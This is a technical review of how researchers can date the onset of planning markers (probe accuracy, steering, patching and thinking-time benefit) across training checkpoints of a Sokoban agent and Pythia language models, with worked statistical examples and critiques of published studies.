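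A network that encodes the agent's current position also contains some information about its future position, even if it has no plan. This is because an agent at the eastern edge can only move away from it, and these agents often return to where they started. The baseline doesn't account for either of these patterns. To test for planning more directly, a researcher could block the direct route back to a known patch and check whether the agent immediately takes the shortest detour through areas it has already explored. Repeating this test at each checkpoint would separate the ability to find a new route from the habit of returning to old places.

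## Turning a curve into a date

Probes, steering, patching and thinking-time tests each give one number per checkpoint, so each produces a curve over training. To get a date, a researcher also needs a rule for which point on the curve counts as the onset. The choice of rule can change which of two markers comes first.

### Four rules

Let *m*(*t*) be the marker's value at checkpoint *t*, and *T* the last checkpoint. The onset can be:

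1. the first crossing, where *m*(*t*) first reaches a fixed threshold *c*;
2. the sustained crossing, where *m*(*t*) reaches *c* and stays there, either for a set number of checkpoints or until the end of training;
3. half of the final value, where *m*(*t*) reaches *m*(*T*)/2 and stays there;
4. the first significant difference from a matched null, which is the same measurement without the supposed information, such as steering with random directions of equal length.

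For the null rule, the researcher computes

*z*(*t*) = (*m*(*t*) − mean of null) / standard deviation of null

and takes the first checkpoint where *z* exceeds a limit such as 2.

Published studies use different criteria for dating. Reblitz-Richardson dated probes on the language model OLMo-2 1B by when their mean accuracy across layers first crossed 0.70. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and addition, and required an accuracy of at least 0.5 at three consecutive checkpoints.

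The first crossing is a risky choice of date when there are many checkpoints, because it may be noise. If a marker has no real effect and its noise is normal and independent, *z* exceeds 2 at any one checkpoint about 2.3% of the time. Over 50 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false crossing is 68%. Requiring three consecutive checkpoints above 2 reduces the chance of a false date to less than 0.1%.

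The null rule also tends to give dates that are too late, and later still when there is less data. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated brain recordings with a true onset at 160 milliseconds. Six methods gave typical estimates 22 to 44 milliseconds too late. For one of them, the delay fell from 34 milliseconds with 50 trials per condition to 18 with 150. A precisely measured marker will therefore seem to start earlier than a noisy one. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues tested the finished agent's probes on about 1.6 million squares but steering on only 200 levels of each type. With samples like these at every checkpoint, the probe could pass the null rule before steering did, even if both effects began together.

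### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe four markers at six checkpoints of a Sokoban agent, labelled in millions of transitions:

| Marker | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe macro F1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Steering success (%) | 5 | 12 | 34 | 46 | 55 | 60 |
| Patching effect (drop in log odds) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
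| Thinking-time gain (percentage points) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Two of the rules, the sustained crossing and half of the final value, give these dates:

| Marker | Fixed threshold | Onset (millions) | Half of final value | Onset (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe macro F1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.43 | 10 |
| Steering success | 50% | 20 | 30% | 5 |
| Patching effect | 1.5 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |
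| Thinking-time gain | 2.0 | 10 | 2.2 | 10 |

With fixed thresholds, the probe succeeds at 10 million transitions and steering at 20 million, so the plan seems to be decodable before the agent uses it. If the threshold is instead half of the final value, steering comes first, at 5 million. A crossing should also be sustained, because the thinking-time gain first passes 2 points at 2 million transitions but falls back at the next checkpoint.

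The null for the probe is a probe on the raw board, which might score 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. The null for steering is random directions, which might succeed in 5, 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10% of levels. The probe's lead over its null ends at 0.50 and doesn't reach half of that until 20 million transitions. Steering's lead ends at 50 percentage points and is already 26 at 5 million. But if the nulls have standard deviations of 0.015 and 8 points, the probe first differs significantly from its null at 2 million, before steering does at 5 million.

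The probe's curve therefore starts to rise first but takes longer to reach half of its final lead. An agent could produce these curves if it began to use a rough plan soon after forming it and the plan then became steadily easier to read.

### Why 0.5 means different things

No single threshold suits F1 scores, steering success rates and log-odds changes. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, but its practical floor depends on the labels and the baseline. For agent approach direction, a probe on nine squares of the raw board scores 0.46, so a score of 0.5 is only slightly better. A steering success rate of 50% may mean little if random directions do nearly as well. A log-odds change has no upper limit, and a drop of 0.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 38%.

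Using one unit for every marker doesn't solve the problem. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same 0.70 threshold to four probes, and their onsets followed the order of how well a classifier could do the task from the words alone:

| Probe | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
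| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 |

The order may reflect how easy each dataset is as much as the order in which the model learned.

A metric can also create a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), consider a task where a model must get *L* symbols right to score at all. If it gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

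accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

With five symbols, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy passes 50% only when *p* reaches 0.87. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of increasing size, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly if they required the whole answer to be right, but improved smoothly if they counted the errors in it. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a test with 200 items cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

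The Sokoban markers could differ for the same reason. The probe is scored on each square separately, while the agent solves a level only if it avoids every fatal mistake. A steady improvement could therefore look early and gradual in the probe score but late and sudden in the solve rate. The thinking-time gain also depends on solve rates.

Some jumps remain with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined intermediate checkpoints on multiple-choice exams. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error on the predicted probabilities) began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that the probability of the correct next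 word can jump between neighbouring checkpoints.

These results rule out the all-or-nothing scoring of answers as the only cause. But measuring probability can also make a steady change look sudden. If the log odds of the right answer rise evenly from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 2% to 98%, with most of the increase in the middle. The date can also depend on the measure. In Billa's experiments, log-probability passed its threshold 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy did.

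### What the checkpoints can resolve

If a marker is already above the threshold at the first checkpoint, its onset is left-censored, meaning it happened at some unknown earlier time. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints each. At step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study, the probes already scored at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correct date is therefore "by step 1,000". This is one reason to be careful with the study's preregistered test of onset times, which had an indeterminate result.

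Earlier checkpoints can narrow the date, and Pythia has 11 before step 1,000, including the untrained network. But a probe may succeed even on random weights, as it did in Billa's task of comparing two numbers. When it does, the untrained network is the right baseline to compare later checkpoints against.

If a marker has not reached the threshold by the last checkpoint, its onset comes later or never. Leaving such runs out of the average onset makes the ability seem to develop earlier than it usually does.

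Between these limits, the spacing of the checkpoints sets the resolution. Suppose marker A first passes at checkpoint *a*, after failing at the previous checkpoint *a*′, and marker B does the same at *b* and *b*′. Ignoring noise, the lag from A to B lies between

*b*′ − *a* and *b* − *a*′

In the invented example, under the half-of-final rule, steering reaches the threshold between 2 and 5 million transitions and the probe between 5 and 10 million, so the probe lags steering by 0 to 8 million. The patching effect reaches the threshold in the same interval as the probe, so either could have come first by up to 5 million.

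An event can fall entirely between two checkpoints. After step 1,000, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to follow a temporary dip in performance on a task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) therefore trained the model again and saved it every 50 steps through that period (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). In the new run, the dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

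The choice of time axis doesn't change which checkpoint passes a threshold, but it changes how long a lag looks. A lag from 1 to 2 million transitions and a lag from 20 to 40 million are both a doubling on a logarithmic axis, although the later one contains 20 times as much training. A linear axis suits questions about how much experience the agent needed, and a logarithmic axis suits changes that slow down as training goes on. Pythia's checkpoint schedule mixes the two, with steps that double up to 512 and are evenly spaced from 1,000. The even spacing of 1,000 steps is a doubling at first but less than 1% of the elapsed training by the end. Reporting each lag as both a difference and a ratio avoids picking whichever axis makes the result look better.

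### Duplicate checkpoints

All of this assumes that each file contains the checkpoint named in its label, which isn't true of some Pythia-2.8B files. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) checked five generations of the model's public repositories. In the newest standard repository, two of the file formats contain the same weights at every step, and these are nearly identical to the final weights of the "deduped" version. A third format contains an exact copy of the "deduped" checkpoint at each step. "Deduped" means that duplicate documents were removed from the training data, although the post concludes that EleutherAI probably trained this version on the standard data. The first two generations of both versions don't have this corruption, and neither do the last two generations of the "deduped" version.

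Identical weights would give a flat curve, so a marker that appears late in training would look left-censored. The copies from the other version are harder to notice because the curve would change normally but belong to the wrong model. According to the blog post, EleutherAI was correcting the files.

Before collecting data, Xun caught the problem by computing a hash of the weights at every checkpoint. A hash is a short code derived from a file's contents, so identical weights give identical hashes, and the check rejects a model if two of its steps have the same hash. Detecting checkpoints copied from another version also requires comparing hashes between the two versions, since each step's hash may be unique within its own repository.

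### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network from different random weights can change when an ability appears, or whether it appears at all. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, testing simple abilities such as repeating a sequence of numbers. They dated each ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. The same ability appeared at very different steps in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

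Averaging the curves of several runs can hide sudden learning. If ten networks each learn an ability suddenly but at different times, their average rises gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a related problem when comparing models of different sizes. Runs of one size fall into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, so the random seed can determine whether improvement with size looks smooth or sudden. It is therefore better to date each run separately and then compare the dates.

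The measurement also adds variation. Reblitz-Richardson split the data for the context-dependent moral probe in four different ways on a single training run, and the onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. A 3,000-step difference between two markers could therefore come from the data split.

### Putting an interval on the lag

A fairer comparison measures each marker against its own null and its own final value. With *n*(*t*) as the null's value at checkpoint *t*, the share of the final lead reached by then is

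share = (*m*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)) / (*m*(*T*) − *n*(*T*))

Researchers can report both when each marker first stays significantly above its null and when its share first stays above one half. If the same marker comes first under both rules, the order doesn't depend on the choice between them. If the two rules give different orders, as in the invented example, researchers should describe the curves instead of reporting a single order.

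The share is meaningless for a marker that never clearly rises above its null, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also depends on when training stops and on whether the marker later declines, as the thinking-time gain may. For a marker that declines, researchers could use the average around its peak as the reference.

Claiming that one marker precedes another requires an uncertainty interval for the lag itself, because the markers' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. *How face perception unfolds over time* describes a bootstrap used in neuroscience, which draws participants at random with replacement, recomputes the two onsets and takes the difference. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of differences. Rousselet also resamples the trials within each participant.

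For neural networks, the equivalent is to draw training runs, then draw test levels within each run, and recompute both onsets each time. The two onsets in each difference should come from the same run, because a run that learns slowly may be late on both markers. With only one run, the interval reflects measurement error but not how much the lag would vary if the agent were retrained. The spacing of the checkpoints adds further uncertainty, however many runs there are.

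### What an order leaves open

Even a reliable order has more than one explanation. For instance, an intervention may work before ordinary behaviour changes. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found this in image generators, where editing the internal representation produced new combinations of features before ordinary prompts could. The model may already have the ability but not yet connect the prompt to it, or the edit may supply something the network cannot yet compute.

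The main possibilities for the markers of planning are:

| Observed order | Explanations it leaves open | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable first, causal use later | The network doesn't use the information yet; the steering direction or strength is wrong; the probe test is more precise | Patching without a probe; equal precision for both tests |
| Steering works before behaviour changes | The network can act on a plan but doesn't form one reliably; the edit uses a route that is normally inactive; the behavioural score is too strict | Patching with the network's own activations; scoring single moves |
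| Behaviour changes before the probe succeeds | The probe looks for the wrong concept; the code is nonlinear; a simple rule produces the behaviour | Other labels and a small nonlinear probe with controls; paired levels that defeat the rule |
| All change together, within the resolution | One change causes all of them; several changes fall between two checkpoints; general skill raises every score | Denser checkpoints; more training runs; a null for each marker |

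## When the markers rise in Sokoban training

Bush and colleagues followed three markers through the early training of their Sokoban agent. They found that the agent's representations of its future moves emerge at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking time, and took this as a sign that the agent uses those representations to plan. The markers do rise together early in training, but nearly everything about the agent improves during that period, so the shared timing is weaker evidence of use than it may seem.

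### Three markers at 50 checkpoints

At each of the 50 checkpoints, which cover the first 50 million transitions, the researchers measured:

1. the probe score, which is the macro F1 of single-square probes for agent approach direction and box push direction in each layer;
2. the newly solved levels, out of 1,000 medium ones, after five thinking steps;
3. plan refinement, which is how much the probes' macro F1 rises between the first and the fifteenth tick of those thinking steps, over 1,000 episodes.

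They refitted the probes each time, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) supports this choice. During a language model's training on code, a probe fitted to the original model lost more accuracy than probes refitted at each step.

The published plots combine the Sokoban markers in four ways:

| Marker | Plotted against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | Training time | Most of the rise comes early |
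| Plan refinement | Training time | Appears early |
| Newly solved levels | Probe score | Strong correlation in every layer |
| Newly solved levels | Plan refinement | Checkpoints that refine their plans more also gain more levels |

Even at the last of these checkpoints, probes score slightly below those on the finished agent, which reach 0.80 to 0.86 for agent approach direction and 0.87 to 0.93 for box push direction. Bush and colleagues call the correlation between probe score and newly solved levels strong, but they give no coefficient and don't report when either marker starts to rise.

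### What the correlation leaves out

The newly solved levels appear only in scatter plots of two markers, with one dot per checkpoint, and are never plotted against training time. A scatter plot can show a close relationship even if one marker rose well before the other.

Suppose marker A switches from 0 to 1 after checkpoint 10 and marker B after checkpoint 12. Of the 50 checkpoints, both markers are on at 38, both are off at 10, and only A is on at 2. Their correlation is

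*r* = (38 × 10 − 2 × 0) / √(40 × 10 × 38 × 12) ≈ 0.89

If B had switched on first, the correlation would be the same. Even with a lag of five checkpoints, it would be 0.76.

Correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints is more informative. In this example, the changes have a correlation of about −0.02 because the two jumps happen at different times. If the researcher moves B's curve two checkpoints earlier, the correlation becomes 1, which shows that B's jump comes two checkpoints after the other. Real curves are noisier, so finding the lag this way would probably take several training runs.

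The shape of the dot plot preserves some information about order. If both markers only ever rise, the two checkpoints where only A is on sit in one corner of the plot, which means A came first. Bush and colleagues interpret their plot somewhat like this, writing that the agent reliably benefits from thinking time only once its representations are "sufficiently formed". On that reading, the plan was decodable before extra thinking time helped, so the plot is evidence of a possible lag between the two.

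Checkpoints with a fair probe score and few newly solved levels may be too weak to solve medium levels, regardless of the plans they form. A small benefit could also go undetected, since gaining 25 levels and losing 15, for a net gain of 10, could happen by chance.

### Everything improves at once

Two markers can also rise together because both depend on the agent's general skill. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, plots the success rate of many checkpoints on ordinary levels against their success rate on medium and hard levels. The checkpoints of a DRC agent and a ResNet fall on the same curve, although thinking time cannot help the ResNet. A tight relationship across checkpoints therefore doesn't require a shared planning mechanism.

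The same pattern appears with information about the present. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers to write out the shortest path through a maze, given a text list of which squares connect. They then trained linear probes to reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single position, just before the path begins. A model can represent the walls without having planned a route. In the better of their two main models, the probes improved most during the same periods of training as the model's performance. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this overlap "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation plays a causal role. Among the many trained models they compared, some did well even though probes could not recover the maze, but the very best had a clear linear representation of it.

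One way to account for general skill is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two markers are related once their relationship with a third quantity has been removed:

*r*(A,B given S) = (*r*(A,B) − *r*(A,S) · *r*(B,S)) / √((1 − *r*(A,S)²)(1 − *r*(B,S)²))

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.89, and each correlates at 0.94 with S, the success rate on ordinary levels. Controlling for S reduces the correlation between A and B to about 0.05. But if the agent solves more levels because it has learned to plan, controlling for S also removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

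Researchers could avoid this problem by training a comparison probe for something the network must compute but that involves no plan, such as which squares the agent can reach without pushing a box. If that probe's score followed the newly solved levels as closely as the plan probes' scores do, the correlation would not be specific to plans.

### Plan refinement as a marker

The best reply to these objections is the third marker. For one checkpoint,

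refinement = F1 at tick 15 − F1 at tick 1

The weights, board, probe and labels are the same at both ticks, and only the activations change. A probe on the raw board would make identical predictions at every tick, so its score could not rise. The refinement therefore can't come from the agent's behaviour being easier to predict at later checkpoints, a confound that is a serious problem for the ordinary probe score.

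*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf et al., 2025) trained transformers to predict the moves of grid-world agents that visit coloured squares in a particular order. A linear probe identified an agent's current goal with growing confidence as the episode went on, but the model was also seeing more of the agent's moves, which revealed the goal. The Sokoban agent receives no new evidence during its thinking steps, so any improvement has to come from the network's own computation.

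Bush and colleagues found refinement in all three layers early in training. Refinement is better evidence of a planning process than a high probe score alone, but it also has weaknesses.

F1 measures agreement with what the agent later does, not the quality of the plan. The agent starts acting from its state at tick 15, so that state has an advantage in predicting its moves. If a level has two equally good routes, the network might favor one at random at tick 1 and settle on one by tick 15. The state at tick 1 would then predict the final route half the time and the state at tick 15 would always predict it, even though the plan had not improved.

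The results of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that choosing between equally good plans is not the main effect of thinking steps in a finished agent. If it were, the agent should improve on about as many levels as it gets worse on. With six thinking steps, their agent did better on about 26% of medium levels, either solving a level it had failed or earning more reward on one it had already solved, and did worse on about 9%. Early checkpoints might behave differently. Researchers could test this by running the decoded box routes in a simulator and counting how many get a box to a target without making the level unsolvable.

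Measuring the increase from tick 1 is another problem. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last of the three ticks in each game step. At tick 1 of a new episode, the network has only begun to process the board, and its recurrent state may not yet have the form that the probes were trained to decode. Part of the increase could come from the state settling into that form. Measuring from tick 3 instead would compare two states of the kind the probes were trained on. This would need no new experiments, because the researchers already decode the plan at every tick.

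The probe is also still external to the agent. In the two-line network from the first section, let *h*₂ move halfway towards *v* at every tick, so that after *n* ticks

*h*₂ = (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) · *v*

and add a little noise. The probe predicts *v* better with each tick because the signal grows relative to the noise. But if *h*₂ has zero weight in the output, the network never uses it. In the Sokoban agent, the extra ticks might similarly improve an estimate of future reward without affecting the choice of moves.

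The path channels identified by Taufeeque and colleagues hold the planned pushes directly, so researchers could record how the channels change during thinking time without fitting a probe. This would remove the concern that the probe itself computes part of the plan. But it would not show when the network began to act on the channels, since at an early checkpoint they might hold a plan that does not yet influence the network's actions.

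Two other agents in the study by Bush and colleagues show that plan refinement and the benefit from thinking time can come apart. The researchers trained both for 100 million transitions and gave them five thinking steps on medium levels:

| Layers | Ticks per game step | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 94.2% | 5.3% |

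In the one-layer agent, the decoded plan also became more accurate over the 45 extra ticks, and steering with probe directions changed which path it took. Yet the extra ticks helped it solve hardly any more levels. If a researcher required a gain of 2%, the nine-layer agent would pass but the one-layer agent would not, despite the internal evidence that it plans. This may be because nine ticks already give the agent most of the computation it can use, or because its plans are too poor for medium levels even after refinement. Either way, we can't assume that plan refinement and the behavioural benefit begin at the same point in training.

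### Causal use is still undated

Bush and colleagues tested only fully trained agents for causal use of the directions that the probes read, so an agent could have begun to depend on those directions at any point in the 250 million transitions of training.

The thinking-time test narrows this down somewhat, because forcing the agent to stand still is an intervention. The board stays the same, so the extra ticks can affect later moves only through the recurrent state. If the pause increases the number of levels a checkpoint solves by more than chance would produce, the checkpoint must be using something it computed during the pause. The test does not show whether this is the plan that the probe decodes.

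A patching experiment could find out. The researcher would run a checkpoint on the same level with and without the pause, then transfer only the part of the difference that the probe can read:

*g*′ = *g*₃ + *P*(*g*₁₅ − *g*₃)

Here *g*₃ is a square's activations after the usual three ticks, *g*₁₅ is its activations after the five thinking steps, and *P* keeps only the part that lies along the probe's class vectors, which span at most five of the 32 dimensions per layer for each concept. If the agent then solves levels it normally solves only after a pause, the decoded plan is enough to produce the benefit of pausing. Transferring the same number of random directions would provide a baseline, and transferring everything except the probe's directions would test whether the benefit depends on them.

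This would connect all three markers at the same checkpoint. As with other interventions, a negative result would be hard to interpret. Transferring the whole state first would help by showing how much of the benefit any patch at that moment can reproduce.

### When thinking time starts to help another agent

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted the benefit from thinking time against training, using an independently trained DRC agent with the same number of layers and ticks. They measured the benefit as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none. The agent benefited strongly by 70 million transitions, out of about two billion. The later version of the study adds that most of the improvement came by then and that the benefit grew a little more until 200 million. After that, it levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

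The studies therefore agree that the benefit arrives early. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Bush and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions in training | 250 million | 2,003 million |
| Period examined | First 50 million | Whole run |
| Thinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| Measure | Newly solved levels | Net change in success rate |
| Penalty per game step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
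| Transitions per weight update | About 320 | 5,120 |

(The figure of 320 assumes that the batch size of 16 counts sequences of 20 transitions, as is usual for this training method.)

How similar the timing looks depends on what we count. The 50 million transitions are 20% of the first agent's training run and the 70 million are 3.5% of the second's, but this difference probably means little because the second run continued for much longer. The number of weight updates may matter more. The second agent had made about 13,700 updates by 70 million transitions, a number the first would have reached by about 4.4 million. If networks learn to use extra thinking time after a certain number of updates, the benefit should appear very early in the experiment by Bush and colleagues. If this learning depends on experience of the game, the benefit should appear closer to the end of their 50 checkpoints.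 Plotting their newly solved levels over the course of training would help separate these possibilities, although the agents also differ in their rewards and in how the board is presented to them.

In the second study, six thinking steps let the finished agent solve another 6.87% of medium levels but made it fail 2.23% that it had solved without them. Counting only the newly solved levels therefore overstates the net gain of 4.64 points by almost half, and the overstatement could be much larger at an early checkpoint.

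The plots by Bush and colleagues stop at 50 million transitions, so they could not have shown the later decline on medium levels. The correlation might weaken over a longer period, because probe scores could keep rising slowly while the benefit from thinking time falls. A close correlation during the first fifth of training doesn't mean that the markers measure the same thing throughout.

### Newer work on game and maze agents

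In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a group of AI agents investigated whether a Sokoban agent plans, without access to the web or the original paper by Bush and colleagues. The researchers had divided that paper's findings into 11 smaller discoveries, and the AI agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at working out how the plans form or using them to change behaviour. This partly supports the findings about the finished network, but the AI agents had only one trained checkpoint, so they could not test whether the markers emerge together.

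*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent through training as it learns to take the shortest path between two points in a simple grid world. The agent's regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, stays roughly constant for long periods and then drops quickly. A measure of the model's complexity rises rapidly at the same transitions. The study doesn't probe for plans, but it suggests another reason markers might rise together. If a Sokoban agent's policy also changes in sudden stages, several abilities could improve between the same two checkpoints even if none depends on the others.

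The missing measurement is feasible. Xun tested language models of six sizes at eight checkpoints each, measuring both what probes could read and whether changing the activations along the probes' directions affected the output.

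## Steering tracked through language-model training

Two studies from September 2026 fitted probes to language models at many training checkpoints and tested whether steering with them changes the output. Researchers have so far done this for the Sokoban agent only after training finished. The two studies examine answer selection and memory for facts in the prompt, not planning, but their method is relevant to dating when planning emerged. Their results seem to conflict, because steering almost never works at any point in training in one study but repairs two thirds of a model's errors by the end of training in the other.

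### Probes succeed and steering fails

Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Of the four families of tasks, one tests only the format of the answer. The other three add, respectively, distracting cues, a learned prior that favours a different answer, and related but wrong material.

For each model, checkpoint and task family, Xun measured:

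1. how well a linear probe reads the answer from the activations at one place in the network;
2. how well the model's own answer score makes the same distinction, where the score is the logit (the raw output score) of the designated answer minus the highest competing logit;
3. how much this answer score changes when the researcher adds a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction.

The first two measurements use AUROC. Pick one example of each class at random: AUROC is the probability that the example from the positive class gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For steering, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the effect of the probe's direction exceeds the average effect of random directions of the same length. The largest model gave these results:

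| Pythia-12B, step | AUROC of the model's answer score | Steering effect (*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.51 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.63 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.56 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.75 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

The probe's AUROC is at least 0.990 at every size and checkpoint. The model's output improves slowly, and steering has no lasting effect.

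Combining the task families gives 48 pairs of model and checkpoint. In 43 of them, steering is indistinguishable from random, with *z* between −2 and 2. In four it makes the answer worse, and in one it helps. About two of 48 comparisons should fall outside these limits by chance, so the single positive result means little. The harmful effects look more systematic, since all four occur at step 1,000 or 2,000. All 12 values from those two checkpoints are negative, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if the values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering often moves individual outputs the wrong way in trained models too, although its average effect was positive.

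Xun had fixed two tests in advance, both of which assume that steerability has a single onset. The first tested whether the onset shifts with model size. The slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87, so the onset could shift in either direction. The second tested whether each model's progress through a series of milestones changes steadily during training. Three models gave a clear slope and three did not, so there was no majority, and the interval for one of the clear slopes excludes zero by only about six trillionths. Under the rules set in advance, both tests were indeterminate, and Xun claims no general law. A replication on two OLMo-2 models pointed in the same direction, but the same rules limited its verdict to "weak".

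Xun describes the overall order as readable first and causal later, but strictly, neither onset has a date. The probe's onset is left-censored, and steering never stays past its threshold. Xun also did not probe the untrained models, so training may not have produced the readable answer. Reblitz-Richardson, by contrast, included step 0 for OLMo-2, where the probe for morally loaded words had a mean accuracy of 0.586. The rise to 0.942 at step 4,000 therefore reflects training.

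### What the failed edits rule out

Xun concludes that the models encode the answer more and more strongly in their activations, while their output depends on it less and less. The steering results don't establish this, because even when an intervention has no effect, the network may use the information elsewhere or along another direction. Xun edits the activations at a single place, and Huang and Chang found that patching can have no effect at the places where a probe reads best.

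The edit's fixed length also makes its effects hard to compare across checkpoints. At step 1,000, the 12B model's activations typically have a component of 0.038 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length 1 is 26 times as large. By the end of training, the component has grown to 2.16, and the edit is less than half its size. The harmful early effects may therefore come from pushing the activations far outside their normal range.

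Compared with the whole activation vector, the edit is probably tiny. If 2.16 is typical of the 12B model's 5,120 dimensions, the vector has a length of about 155 and the edit is roughly 0.6% of that. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling each edit to the activations it changes:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* |*h*| *v*

Here *v* has length 1, so *α* is the size of the edit as a fraction of the vector's length.

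Comparing the edit with random directions of the same length can't show whether the edit was too weak, because the random ones may be too weak as well. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested but does not list the strengths.

Even where the failed edits are large compared with the normal component along the probe's direction, they never change the answer score by more than 0.016 logits, which would turn a 50% chance between two answers into 50.4%. At the two largest sizes, the change is below the noise floor that Xun reports. Ordinary movements along this one direction therefore seem to have little influence on the answer.

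Xun divides the effect of the edit by the normal component along the direction and gets at most 0.11% for the three largest models at the end of training. A fall in this ratio during training doesn't show that the direction's influence is shrinking. The edit has a fixed length, so the ratio falls whenever the component grows, even if each unit along the direction affects the output as much as before. Multiplying the effect by the component would better estimate what the component contributes. For the final 12B model, this gives about 0.005 logits, which is still very little.

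The network may nevertheless depend on the answer, because a good direction for reading can be a bad one for writing. Suppose one unit holds the answer *a* plus some noise *n*, and another holds only the noise:

*h*₁ = *a* + *n*, *h*₂ = *n*

The best linear probe computes *h*₁ − *h*₂, which recovers *a* exactly. If the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, it depends on *a*, but an edit along the probe's direction doesn't change it because the edit raises *h*₁ and lowers *h*₂ by the same amount. The difference between the average activations for two answers lies along *h*₁ alone, and an edit in that direction changes the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the direction that is easiest to read from and "pattern" for the direction in which the activations move.

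A probe can have this problem even if it is accurate on new data. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, a probe trained without a penalty on large weights had less than a tenth of a penalised probe's error on held-out data, yet steering with it did almost nothing. Their probes predict quantities, while Xun's separate two classes, so this is only a possible explanation of Xun's results.

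Larger edits don't guarantee that steering works early in training either. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of CrystalCoder after briefly fine-tuning each one on dialogues. They added vectors multiplied by 40 in each of the top ten layers. Anger became steerable only about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger earlier. On multiple-choice questions, early steering lowered accuracy and later steering raised it. The anger vectors resembled noise until about 48% of the way through training, so a late onset could mean that the researchers lacked a good vector, that the network did not respond to one, or both.

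### A poor target or an unresponsive network

Ravulapalli and Chadha partly separated these explanations in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their prompts list several entities, each with a one-word task, followed by filler text and a question about one entity's task. The entity-task pairs are new in every trial, so the model cannot answer from general knowledge. With six pairs, picking one of the listed tasks at random gives the right answer 16.7% of the time.

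Their repair method comes from an earlier study, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), *Legible Failures*. Whenever the model's answer differs from the one that a probe reads in its activations, the researchers push the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's:

*h*′ = *h* + 0.5 |*h*| *u*

where *u* has length 1. If the two answers agree, they leave the activations alone. The method never uses the true answer. In Pythia-1.4B, it repaired a share of 0.019 of the errors early in training and 0.668 at the end. In Pythia-6.9B, the share rose from 0.158 to 0.511.

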